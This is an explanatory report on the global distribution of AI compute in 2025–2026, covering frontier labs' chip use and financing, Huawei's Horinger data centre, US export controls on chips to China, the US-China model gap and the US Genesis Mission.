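Both percentages are educated guesses, and the order of DeepMind and OpenAI depends on them. DeepMind would match OpenAI's median if it had 51 per cent of Google's running chips instead of 46, and the plausible range for that share is 32 to 67 per cent. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and the intervals have the usual skewed shape, the probability that OpenAI was ahead is about 60 per cent, which is too low to support a ranking. By the same calculation, SpaceX's AI division almost certainly used less than either of them.

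The estimate for Meta has the same weakness, because Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram. The analysts assume that its AI laboratory gets about half of the chips.

No comparable table exists for late 2026, but the order has probably changed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In May, some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which would erase OpenAI's lead. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had reached about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year. Without Colossus 1, SpaceX had at most 1.1 million left for its own laboratory, and Google's rental and the larger Anthropic deal reduced that further.

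### Who owns the chips

Ownership is far more concentrated than use. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two thirds of the world's AI compute, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owns about a quarter. "Own" is used a little loosely here, since outside investors hold stakes in some data centres, including some of xAI's, and lenders may hold the chips as security.

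The five laboratories in the table used about 6.1 million H100e in total. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. Assuming installation takes three months, perhaps 16 million of those were running, and the laboratories' share was about 38 per cent. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running and the share could approach half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the share was probably below half. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robots.

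Google therefore leads clearly in chip ownership but not in models, where two companies that own almost none of their chips rank above it. Google could in principle move more compute to DeepMind, but it could then no longer rent those chips out or use them to place advertisements. Musk made a similar calculation at SpaceX. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told staff that the money each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores, and that a company unable to cover the cost of its chips could go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

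### How Anthropic paid for its growth

Anthropic used about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, roughly half as much as OpenAI or DeepMind. A year later it used nearly six times as much. Its spending on cloud compute rose from $2.5 billion in 2024 to $6.8 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion on cloud compute and other infrastructure. Over the longer run, its cloud compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

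Customers paid for much of this. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, largely because programmers and companies wanted its coding agents. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest operating expense, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute is a healthy ratio, but a draft of the company's prospectus showed a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), and compute accounts for only a small part of that loss.

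Anthropic then went public, selling 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. At the third quarter's rate of spending, $81 billion would pay for about two years of compute. But Anthropic has committed to between $542 billion and $567 billion of future compute and infrastructure, so the largest share sale on record covers about a seventh of that. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and later investors.

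Almost all of that money will go to rent. Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

### When the landlord is also an investor and a rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and sell competing ones. Google also designs the TPU chips that Anthropic uses. Anthropic's prospectus warns that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn enough about Anthropic's operations to inform their own strategies. Such warnings are standard in a prospectus, because a company that leaves out a risk may be sued later. But Google does have to choose how to divide its chips between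 DeepMind and paying customers.

However, Google owns shares in Anthropic. If it withheld chips from the company, it would lose rent and damage its own investment. It might still do so if it believed that DeepMind could take Anthropic's place at the frontier.

SpaceX could hurt Anthropic sooner. Once the whole order is delivered, Anthropic will owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as it spent on all its compute and infrastructure between July and September. SpaceX can give notice on the first agreement in January 2027 and take back those chips by early April. It can take back the rest by the end of May. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that both dates fall before much of the replacement capacity arrives. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's planned compute depends on suppliers' financing, buildings or permits, or on contracts that can end early,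 and only $4.3 billion of it is due by the end of September 2027.

SpaceX would suffer too. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter, or about $5 billion. In June SpaceX told the American stock market regulator that it could "easily" find other tenants because compute was so scarce. Google's rent supports that claim, as do reports of talks with Microsoft and of another contract, worth $1.1 billion a month, due to start in December. While the shortage lasts, SpaceX can replace Anthropic more easily than Anthropic can replace SpaceX. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could use the same 90-day clause to demand a lower price or leave.

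*'I was clearly wrong'* (2026) reports that Musk promised in a social media post in July to "never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly". The promise is not binding, however, and SpaceX's shareholders may eventually disagree with him about the best use of the chips.

Anthropic's best protection is its ability to move work between suppliers. It spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips in several companies' data centres, so losing one supplier would reduce its capacity but not halt its work. It is also starting a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the computers for five years. The programme will reduce its dependence on competitors, although it will depend on the new partners.

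In terms of the four questions, Anthropic's customers and investors pay, other companies own the hardware, and Anthropic's managers direct the research. The power to stop the work is divided. No single hardware owner could end Anthropic's research, but within a few months SpaceX could force Anthropic to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

### Does compute predict the best model?

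The three laboratories with the most compute in December 2025 made the three highest-ranked public models a year later. Within that group the order changed:

| Developer | Rank by compute, December 2025 | Rank of best public model, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 (nearly tied) | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (nearly tied) | 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 |
| Meta and SpaceX | 4 and 5 | outside the top three |

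The rank correlation between the five developers' compute and the quality of their models is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on whether Meta or SpaceX comes fourth for models. A value of 1 would mean the two orderings were identical, and −1 that they were exact opposites. With only five developers, a random ordering would produce a correlation at least as high 12 to 18 per cent of the time. The comparison also leaves out developers with much less compute. Hundreds of companies and universities have tried to build language models with a few thousand chips or fewer, and none of them leads. A very large supply of compute therefore seems necessary to reach the frontier, but differences of 30 or 40 per cent among those who have it predict little about whose model is best. Epoch AI likewise describes the five developers as the richest in compute but "not necessarily the leaders in model quality".

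Compute helped Anthropic improve its models, but Anthropic could afford the SpaceX chips because customers already preferred its models. Its supply of compute grew very quickly during 2026, and Fable 5.2 came out in November, so the timing gives some support to the argument that Anthropic took the lead only after it had caught up on compute. But Musk was already calling Anthropic the leader in early July, on the strength of models it had released in June. The SpaceX chips were still being delivered in May and June, too late to have contributed much to those models.

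Meta's record counts against the view that money decides who leads. It had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s by late 2024 and used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model it disclosed in 2025, but never released the model. It then spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in Scale AI's Alexandr Wang, and offered leading researchers enormous pay. More than a year later, none of its models is in the top three. This also counts against the simplest version of the view that talent decides. Hiring famous researchers does not give a company a team that has trained several generations of models together, as Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all had. That difference plausibly explains Meta's results, but nobody outside the companies can measure its effect.

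Some of the apparent gap in compute comes from the chips companies use to serve users. OpenAI was serving around a billion people, many of whom paid nothing. In 2025 it split its compute roughly equally between research and inference, which left about 870,000 H100e for research and training. Anthropic devoted more than half of its compute spending to research. The share of its chips used for research is unknown, but at 73 per cent it would have matched OpenAI's research compute with a much smaller fleet.

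SpaceX now faces the same competition for chips within the company. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot reached 800,000 paying weekly users by early November, and that Musk called the cost of serving them "unsustainably high" compared with the revenue. Rental contracts take up still more of the supply. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has pushed aside internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. SpaceX's laboratory may fall further behind because renting chips to its competitors pays so well.

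Better methods also let a company do more with the same number of chips. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed relatively little compute for their final training runs, so a company with half as many chips could have done the same runs, but it would have had to run fewer of the smaller experiments that researchers do beforehand to test data, training methods and designs.

Owning chips could become a better predictor of who has the best model as spare capacity runs out. If Anthropic and OpenAI together used 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadrupled their use each year while the total supply tripled, they would have about 40 per cent in two and a half years and more than 80 per cent in five. Long before then, they would be bidding for chips that Google, Meta and SpaceX wanted for themselves, and those companies would have more reason to keep them.

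SpaceX is still developing its own models. It announced plans in November to spend $74 billion on data centres in Arizona and Texas, and Musk predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. Even if he is right, SpaceX may not take the lead, because Anthropic's Fable 5.2 already scores seven points higher than Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index.

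## Huawei's data centre at Horinger and the Chinese developers

China's best AI developers are only months behind the American leaders, although they have far less compute. At the end of 2025, each of the five biggest American laboratories was using computing power equivalent to between about 600,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Huawei, the telecoms company that designs China's leading AI chips, had the equivalent of only about 81,000 at its new data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, as late as August 2026.

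### From bare ground to 81,000 H100e

In October 2023, after an official ceremony, contractors began clearing land for the data centre in three zones near Hohhot, the regional capital. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the site from that date. The West and South zones later gained enough cooling equipment for AI chips, but the North zone did not, so Epoch AI counts no chips there.

| Date | What the images showed | Buildings running | IT power | Compute (H100e) |
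|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing in all three zones | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February 2025 | Building 1 complete, building 4 missing some cooling towers, shells of buildings 2 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | Building 1 finished, with fans turning | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | Water vapour above building 1, but none above building 4 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 finished, with fans turning and cars parked in front | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
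| August 2026 | Building 5 finished, with fans turning; building 6 under construction | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |

Spinning fans are the most useful clue that the computers are working, because they show that the cooling is on. A finished roof is weaker evidence. A satellite's camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. In March 2026 building 4 had its cooling towers, but the analysts saw no vapour and a crane still stood over the building, so they did not count it until May.

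Building 2 should start up next. A local government announcement dated its completion filing to around 23 September, and the analysts allow three more months to install servers. The building would bring the site to about 104,000 H100e in late December. The analysts expect building 6 to raise the total to 141,000 in early 2028. Work on building 3 had not begun in August, and a second phase that could bring the campus to 50 buildings is unconfirmed.

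Horinger has roughly 5.5 per cent as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2, which had about 1,475,000 H100e in late November. The number of buildings explains only part of the difference. An average Horinger building has 57 MW of IT power, a little over half that of a building at Abilene, but only about a fifth of the compute.

### Why megawatts mislead across countries

Dividing a site's compute by its power gives the computing capacity it gets from each kilowatt:

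compute per kilowatt = H100e ÷ IT power in kilowatts

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the figures for Google's Nebraska site, which is of similar size:

| Site and date | IT power | Compute (H100e) | H100e per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 0.48 |
| Omaha, September 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 0.84 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 351 MW | 141,000 | 0.40 |
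| Omaha, mid-2028 (projected) | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2.3 |

Measured by electricity, Horinger is 72 per cent of Omaha's size today and would reach 89 per cent in 2028. But its compute is only 41 per cent of Omaha's today and would fall to 16 per cent over the same period.

The age of the chips matters more than the country. Omaha's first building, which opened in April 2024, has about 0.51 H100e per kilowatt, almost the same as Horinger. Its third, which opened this summer with newer Google chips, has about 1.4. Google can keep adding better chips, while Horinger's ratio is due to get worse. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950 chips. The analysts assume that the version installed there performs about half as many 8-bit operations as an H100, and that 76 per cent of the racks will be in use, the reported rate for the area:

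100,000 × 0.76 × 0.5 = 38,000 H100e

The building would draw about 135 MW, which works out at less than 0.3 H100e per kilowatt.

The comparison is affected by the assumption about racks, which the analysts apply to every Horinger building. If their power estimates are for full buildings, the site would have 0.63 H100e per kilowatt with no racks empty, still a quarter less than Omaha.

At 0.40 H100e per kilowatt, Horinger would need about 2.25 GW to match Omaha's projected compute of 904,000 H100e. China could probably supply that much power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation. A national programme called Eastern Data, Western Compute also steers data centres to regions with cheap power, such as Inner Mongolia. The chips would be much harder to obtain, because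 904,000 H100e is more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

### Too little memory and too few good chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's.

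Memory is the tightest limit. A processor can calculate only as fast as numbers reach it, so the best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Thousands of tiny wires connect the two. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, by which time Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates where the memory for Huawei's 2026 chips comes from:

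| Huawei chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory of a kind that Chinese firms make in quantity |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16 per cent of the chips use Chinese HBM, and the stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Huawei's whole domestic supply in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion and raise its output to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

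Huawei's other problem is making the processors. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which come from the Dutch company ASML. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into each square millimetre of chip, half as many as TSMC will in Nvidia's new Rubin chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with 90 per cent of TSMC's.

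Large pieces of silicon suffer most, because one defect can ruin the whole piece. A common formula for the share that works is

working share = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area. Suppose that half of all pieces work at 665 square millimetres, the size of each of the two processors in the 910C. The same defect rate would let 66 per cent work at 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei chose for the Ascend 950. Since more of the smaller pieces fit on a wafer, SMIC would get about 2.2 times as many good ones. The price is a weaker chip, which is why Horinger's newest building may get less compute from each kilowatt than its older ones.

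Even Huawei's current chips are partly foreign-made. A teardown of a 910C, one of the two types that analysts believe Horinger uses, found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend processors for Huawei in breach of the controls.

Huawei's best way to compete is to connect more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a new system is meant to link 8,192. Memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed for some work, such as serving users, which involves repeatedly reading a model's parameters from memory. Huawei's 950DT may cost about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices the two offer the same memory speed per dollar, so Huawei's chips are more competitive for serving users than for training.

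Huawei's software makes training harder still. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia's. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek has since tuned its V4 model to run on the Ascend 950, and more such work would help Huawei find and fix faults in its software.

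### The developers and the sites at Ulanqab

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, the largest of which had 2.8 trillion parameters in July, according to Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Alibaba, which runs online shops and a cloud business, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, are much larger competitors.

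The start-ups earn very little by American standards. Z.ai's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing reported 2024 revenue of 312 million yuan, about $43 million. OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year, more than 80 times as much. Z.ai has grown since, but so have its American rivals, and Anthropic alone took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can also sell access to it.

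Alibaba and ByteDance each take in well over $100 billion a year, mostly from shopping, advertising and other businesses, so they could afford many more chips than they can get. McGuire found in late 2025 that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and blamed the difference mainly on the chip shortage.

ByteDance may already be using a site larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia, owned by the data centre operator VNET. Four buildings have been running there since December 2025, with about 123,000 H100e and 221 MW of IT power. VNET says the campus handles training for language models, but the link to ByteDance is speculative. Epoch AI expects nine buildings to be running by late 2027 or early 2028, with 388,000 H100e and 700 MW, and two more to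 follow later.

A second Ulanqab project is known only from news reports. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays Bloomberg's account of a site of roughly one gigawatt, which could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the site or the order. If the gigawatt is facility power, about 714 MW would reach the computers. At the H100e per megawatt of the existing Ulanqab campus and Horinger's building 6, that would support between about 200,000 and 400,000 H100e. This is at most two fifths of Abilene's total, though the site would use nearly as much electricity. Even the lower figure would require some 400,000 Ascend 950DTs, more than Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Stronger chips due by 2028 could improve on both figures.

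### How many months behind?

To express a capability gap in months, analysts take the best open-weight model's score on a test and find out when a closed model first scored as high:

gap = date of comparison − date when a closed model first reached that score

Counting back Raschka's 93-day gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro from 3 December gives 1 September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 that month, which fits Willison's observation at K3.1 Pro's launch on 23 October that only Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Intelligence Index, 58 against 55. The same calculation on launch day would have given 52 days, because the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

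The gap can look different when measured in points. According to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), K3.1 Pro cut the distance between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. Less than three weeks later, Fable 5.2 widened it to 10.

The size of the gap depends even more on the choice of test. Epoch AI's four-month average was for general ability. Its *Open-weight models* page reports a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. It also reports a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

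British and American government testers agree that open-weight models are behind the frontier in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cybersecurity.

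Developers can also tune a model to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The larger gap on the private tests is consistent with tuning, although those tests may measure different skills.

Estimates of how far a single model lags can differ by months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, 9.8 months behind because it matched Claude 3 Opus on the Intelligence Index. The research firm SemiAnalysis used four other tests and found that V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months before V3.

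A gap of three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for general ability, and six or seven months for cybersecurity. Both estimates compare models that the public can use. American companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so the gap between the best models on each side is probably longer.

### What the export controls forbid

Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that stayed below the limit. The government then restricted some of those too, but in late 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the H200. Under a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026, officials consider H200 applications case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers must certify that American buyers have enough supply, and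 must submit the chips for testing in the United States.

McGuire opposed the change. He calculated that three million H200s would give China more compute in one year than its own factories could make until at least 2028. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the compute of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, worries instead about Chinese developers switching to Huawei. He called DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, because every model that developers adapt to Huawei makes Nvidia's software less necessary. Huang has a financial interest in selling chips, but his argument does not depend on it. The argument is weak on timing, because Huawei may gain better software within a few years but, on Epoch AI's forecast, will still lack the memory to make enough chips.

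Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries. In May 2026 American officials issued guidance confirming that sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies need a licence wherever the buyer is, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Chinese companies could still rent chips that somebody else owned.

The rule that took effect on 19 November covers renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms. Sellers need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Linked data centres count as one.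 Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

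1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is less than 1 per cent of Horinger's compute. At full speed, 758 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount that defines a frontier model under California's law. The limit allows experiments and small commercial services, but not training at the frontier.

The rule has already led Moonshot to cancel a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot usually allows six months between major releases. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This is a worst-case forecast,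 and the American government could still grant licences.

### Will the gap narrow or widen?

The record so far favours those who expect the American lead to narrow. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts put the lead at three years or more when the first chip controls began in 2022. By July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, Chow wrote that it had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, but others reached similar conclusions. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes an American scholar who called the gap "narrow and fragile" in September.

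佘 adds that Moonshot released K3.1 Pro after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. If Chinese developers depended wholly on training on American models' answers, they should have stopped improving. Moonshot credits the progress of its Kimi K3 to new designs, including a better way of adjusting parameters during training. Those designs are real advances, but a single release soon after the crackdown is weak evidence against such dependence. Anthropic disclosed in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Answers that Moonshot collected before then could still have helped to train K3.1 Pro.

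Those who expect the gap to widen point out that Z.ai has since missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. The model is still unreleased, partly because of the defences against distillation, and the new chip rule could delay it into 2027. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, instead. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that their lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if they lost distillation completely, according to The News International. DeepSeek's staff know their own methods better than outsiders do, so their estimate deserves some weight, although it was reported through unnamed sources.

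*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Interconnects, a newsletter about open-weight models, predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users. It argues that the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability, because revenue brings the investment that pays for the next model.

A simple model shows what a slower release schedule would do. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and a developer is always the same distance behind on the day it releases a model. Its lag then grows until the next release, and on average

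average lag = lag at release + (months between releases ÷ 2)

K3.1 Pro was about 1.7 months behind the frontier at launch. If Moonshot released a model that close to the frontier every six months, its average lag would be 4.7 months. With one such release a year, it would be 7.7 months. But China has several developers, and if two of them each released one such model a year, six months apart, the best Chinese model would again be 4.7 months behind on average.

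The argument that the gap will widen looks stronger for 2027, because the small gaps of 2026 are for models that developers trained before the November rule. How far it widens depends on how many licences and H200 sales Washington approves, and on whether Chinese developers find other ways to use American chips.

### One competitor or many?

The Chinese state puts more money into chips than into models. After a 2017 national plan identified hardware as a weakness, it has supported SMIC through large investment funds and subsidies. It also decides where much of the computing should go. Under the Eastern Data, Western Compute programme, Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects, and VNET announced its Ulanqab campus with the city government.

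These companies have a mix of state and private owners. State investors hold large stakes in SMIC. VNET's partner at Ulanqab, Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, belongs to a group that the Shandong provincial government controls. Huawei describes itself as employee-owned, Alibaba and Z.ai are publicly traded, and DeepSeek's founder controls the company. The companies' managers and scientists direct the research, and most of the money for it comes from customers, investors or the companies' other businesses.

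The Chinese state has much more power over developers through prohibition than through ownership. It has blocked imports of Nvidia's H20, a chip they wanted. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, and the later American decision on the H200 is consistent with that. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The state can also intervene more drastically, as in November 2020, when regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start.

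Judged by the four questions, the leading Chinese developers are company efforts, but China's government can stop them more easily than the American government could stop Anthropic or OpenAI. The American government also has some of that power over them, since it can cut off the overseas chips that Moonshot rents.

These companies compete hard with one another. Blablová and Rahman write that Chinese state media called the crowd of developers the "Hundred Model War", and that the country's chips are spread among dozens of companies. Even Huawei has to compete for Chinese memory with Alibaba, Baidu and others that design their own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of the output of CXMT, the main Chinese memory supplier, to fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028. But publishing weights lets the developers learn from each other's models, which partly offsets the disadvantage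 of being divided.

If Beijing combined all Chinese firms' AI compute, the total would be large but not dominant. Foreign Affairs estimates that these firms control about a tenth of the world's AI compute, which implies roughly 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million. A single Chinese programme would also have to make Nvidia and Huawei chips work together across distant sites, and it would leave Alibaba, ByteDance and the other Chinese firms without compute to serve their customers.

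## The US Genesis Mission and proposals for a national AI project

The United States has no single programme for frontier AI either. Its government runs the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". So far the mission mostly gives scientists access to AI that companies have built. People who want a real Manhattan Project for AI want something much larger.

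### What the mission does

The White House's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the energy secretary to build a platform that connects government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train "scientific foundation models", which learn from data in a field such as fusion or biology, and to run AI agents that plan experiments and test hypotheses. The Department of Energy (2026) wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

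The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons, supply most of the Genesis Mission's machines, data and staff. They also received most of the first $320 million in awards, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). In December 2025, 24 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, signed memoranda of understanding with the department. Such memoranda are rarely binding. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) says the signatories either had projects under way or had "expressed interest".

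In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited research teams to apply for $293 million. It offered small teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and larger teams $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to a department presentation. More than 5,000 proposals arrived, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). In July the department chose 278, or about one in eighteen, for awards totalling $250 million. In October it added 12 large awards worth $159 million, including one for a simulated copy of a fusion machine and another for microchips that can survive in space. Together the two rounds exceed the original $293 million by more than $100 million, so either the department found more money or the totals overlap.

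The Department of Energy now uses "Super Intelligence" for the AI tools its scientists work with, so the title *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) could mislead someone who read nothing else. None of the 12 projects aims to build a general-purpose system more capable than any person.

Officials demonstrated the platform in Washington on 22 July 2026, a month before the order's deadline for a first working version. The audience watched a recorded video, which disappointed some, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The video showed a "Model Access Gateway" through which a scientist can choose a frontier model and start using it without a separate purchase. An official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory said her team had spent several months working to let users from different institutions log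 in with one account, which was both a technical and an administrative problem.

### Who pays, owns, directs and can stop it

Taxpayers provide most of the Genesis Mission's money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments in July (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Partners promised a further $800 million that month. In October eleven companies promised $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). It is unclear whether the October total includes the partners' July promises.

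The companies are giving AI tools and computing credits, which presumably cost them less than their stated value. Microsoft's $60 million, for example, consists of $40 million in credits and $20 million in engineering and other support. The gifts also introduce thousands of scientists to the donors' products.

These sums are small compared with a frontier developer's budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September, a rate at which $293 million would last less than three days. The largest standard award, $15 million, could not pay for one frontier training run. At a third of its peak speed, an H100 would need about 42 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $1.50 an hour, a low price for 2026, that comes to $63 million, about four times the award.

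Ownership of the hardware is mixed. The national laboratories have their own supercomputers, but the department is adding Lux through a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice through one with Oracle and Nvidia. When the department announced the AMD partnership in 2025, an official said that the companies would provide the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power.

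Kratsios leads the mission overall, and the energy secretary sets its priorities within the department. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, runs the mission day to day. Scientists from laboratories, universities and companies direct the projects, and companies are the most common kind of participant in the first 278 teams. The government trains specialised scientific models itself but depends on companies for general-purpose models, and those companies decide how the models behave and when to replace them.

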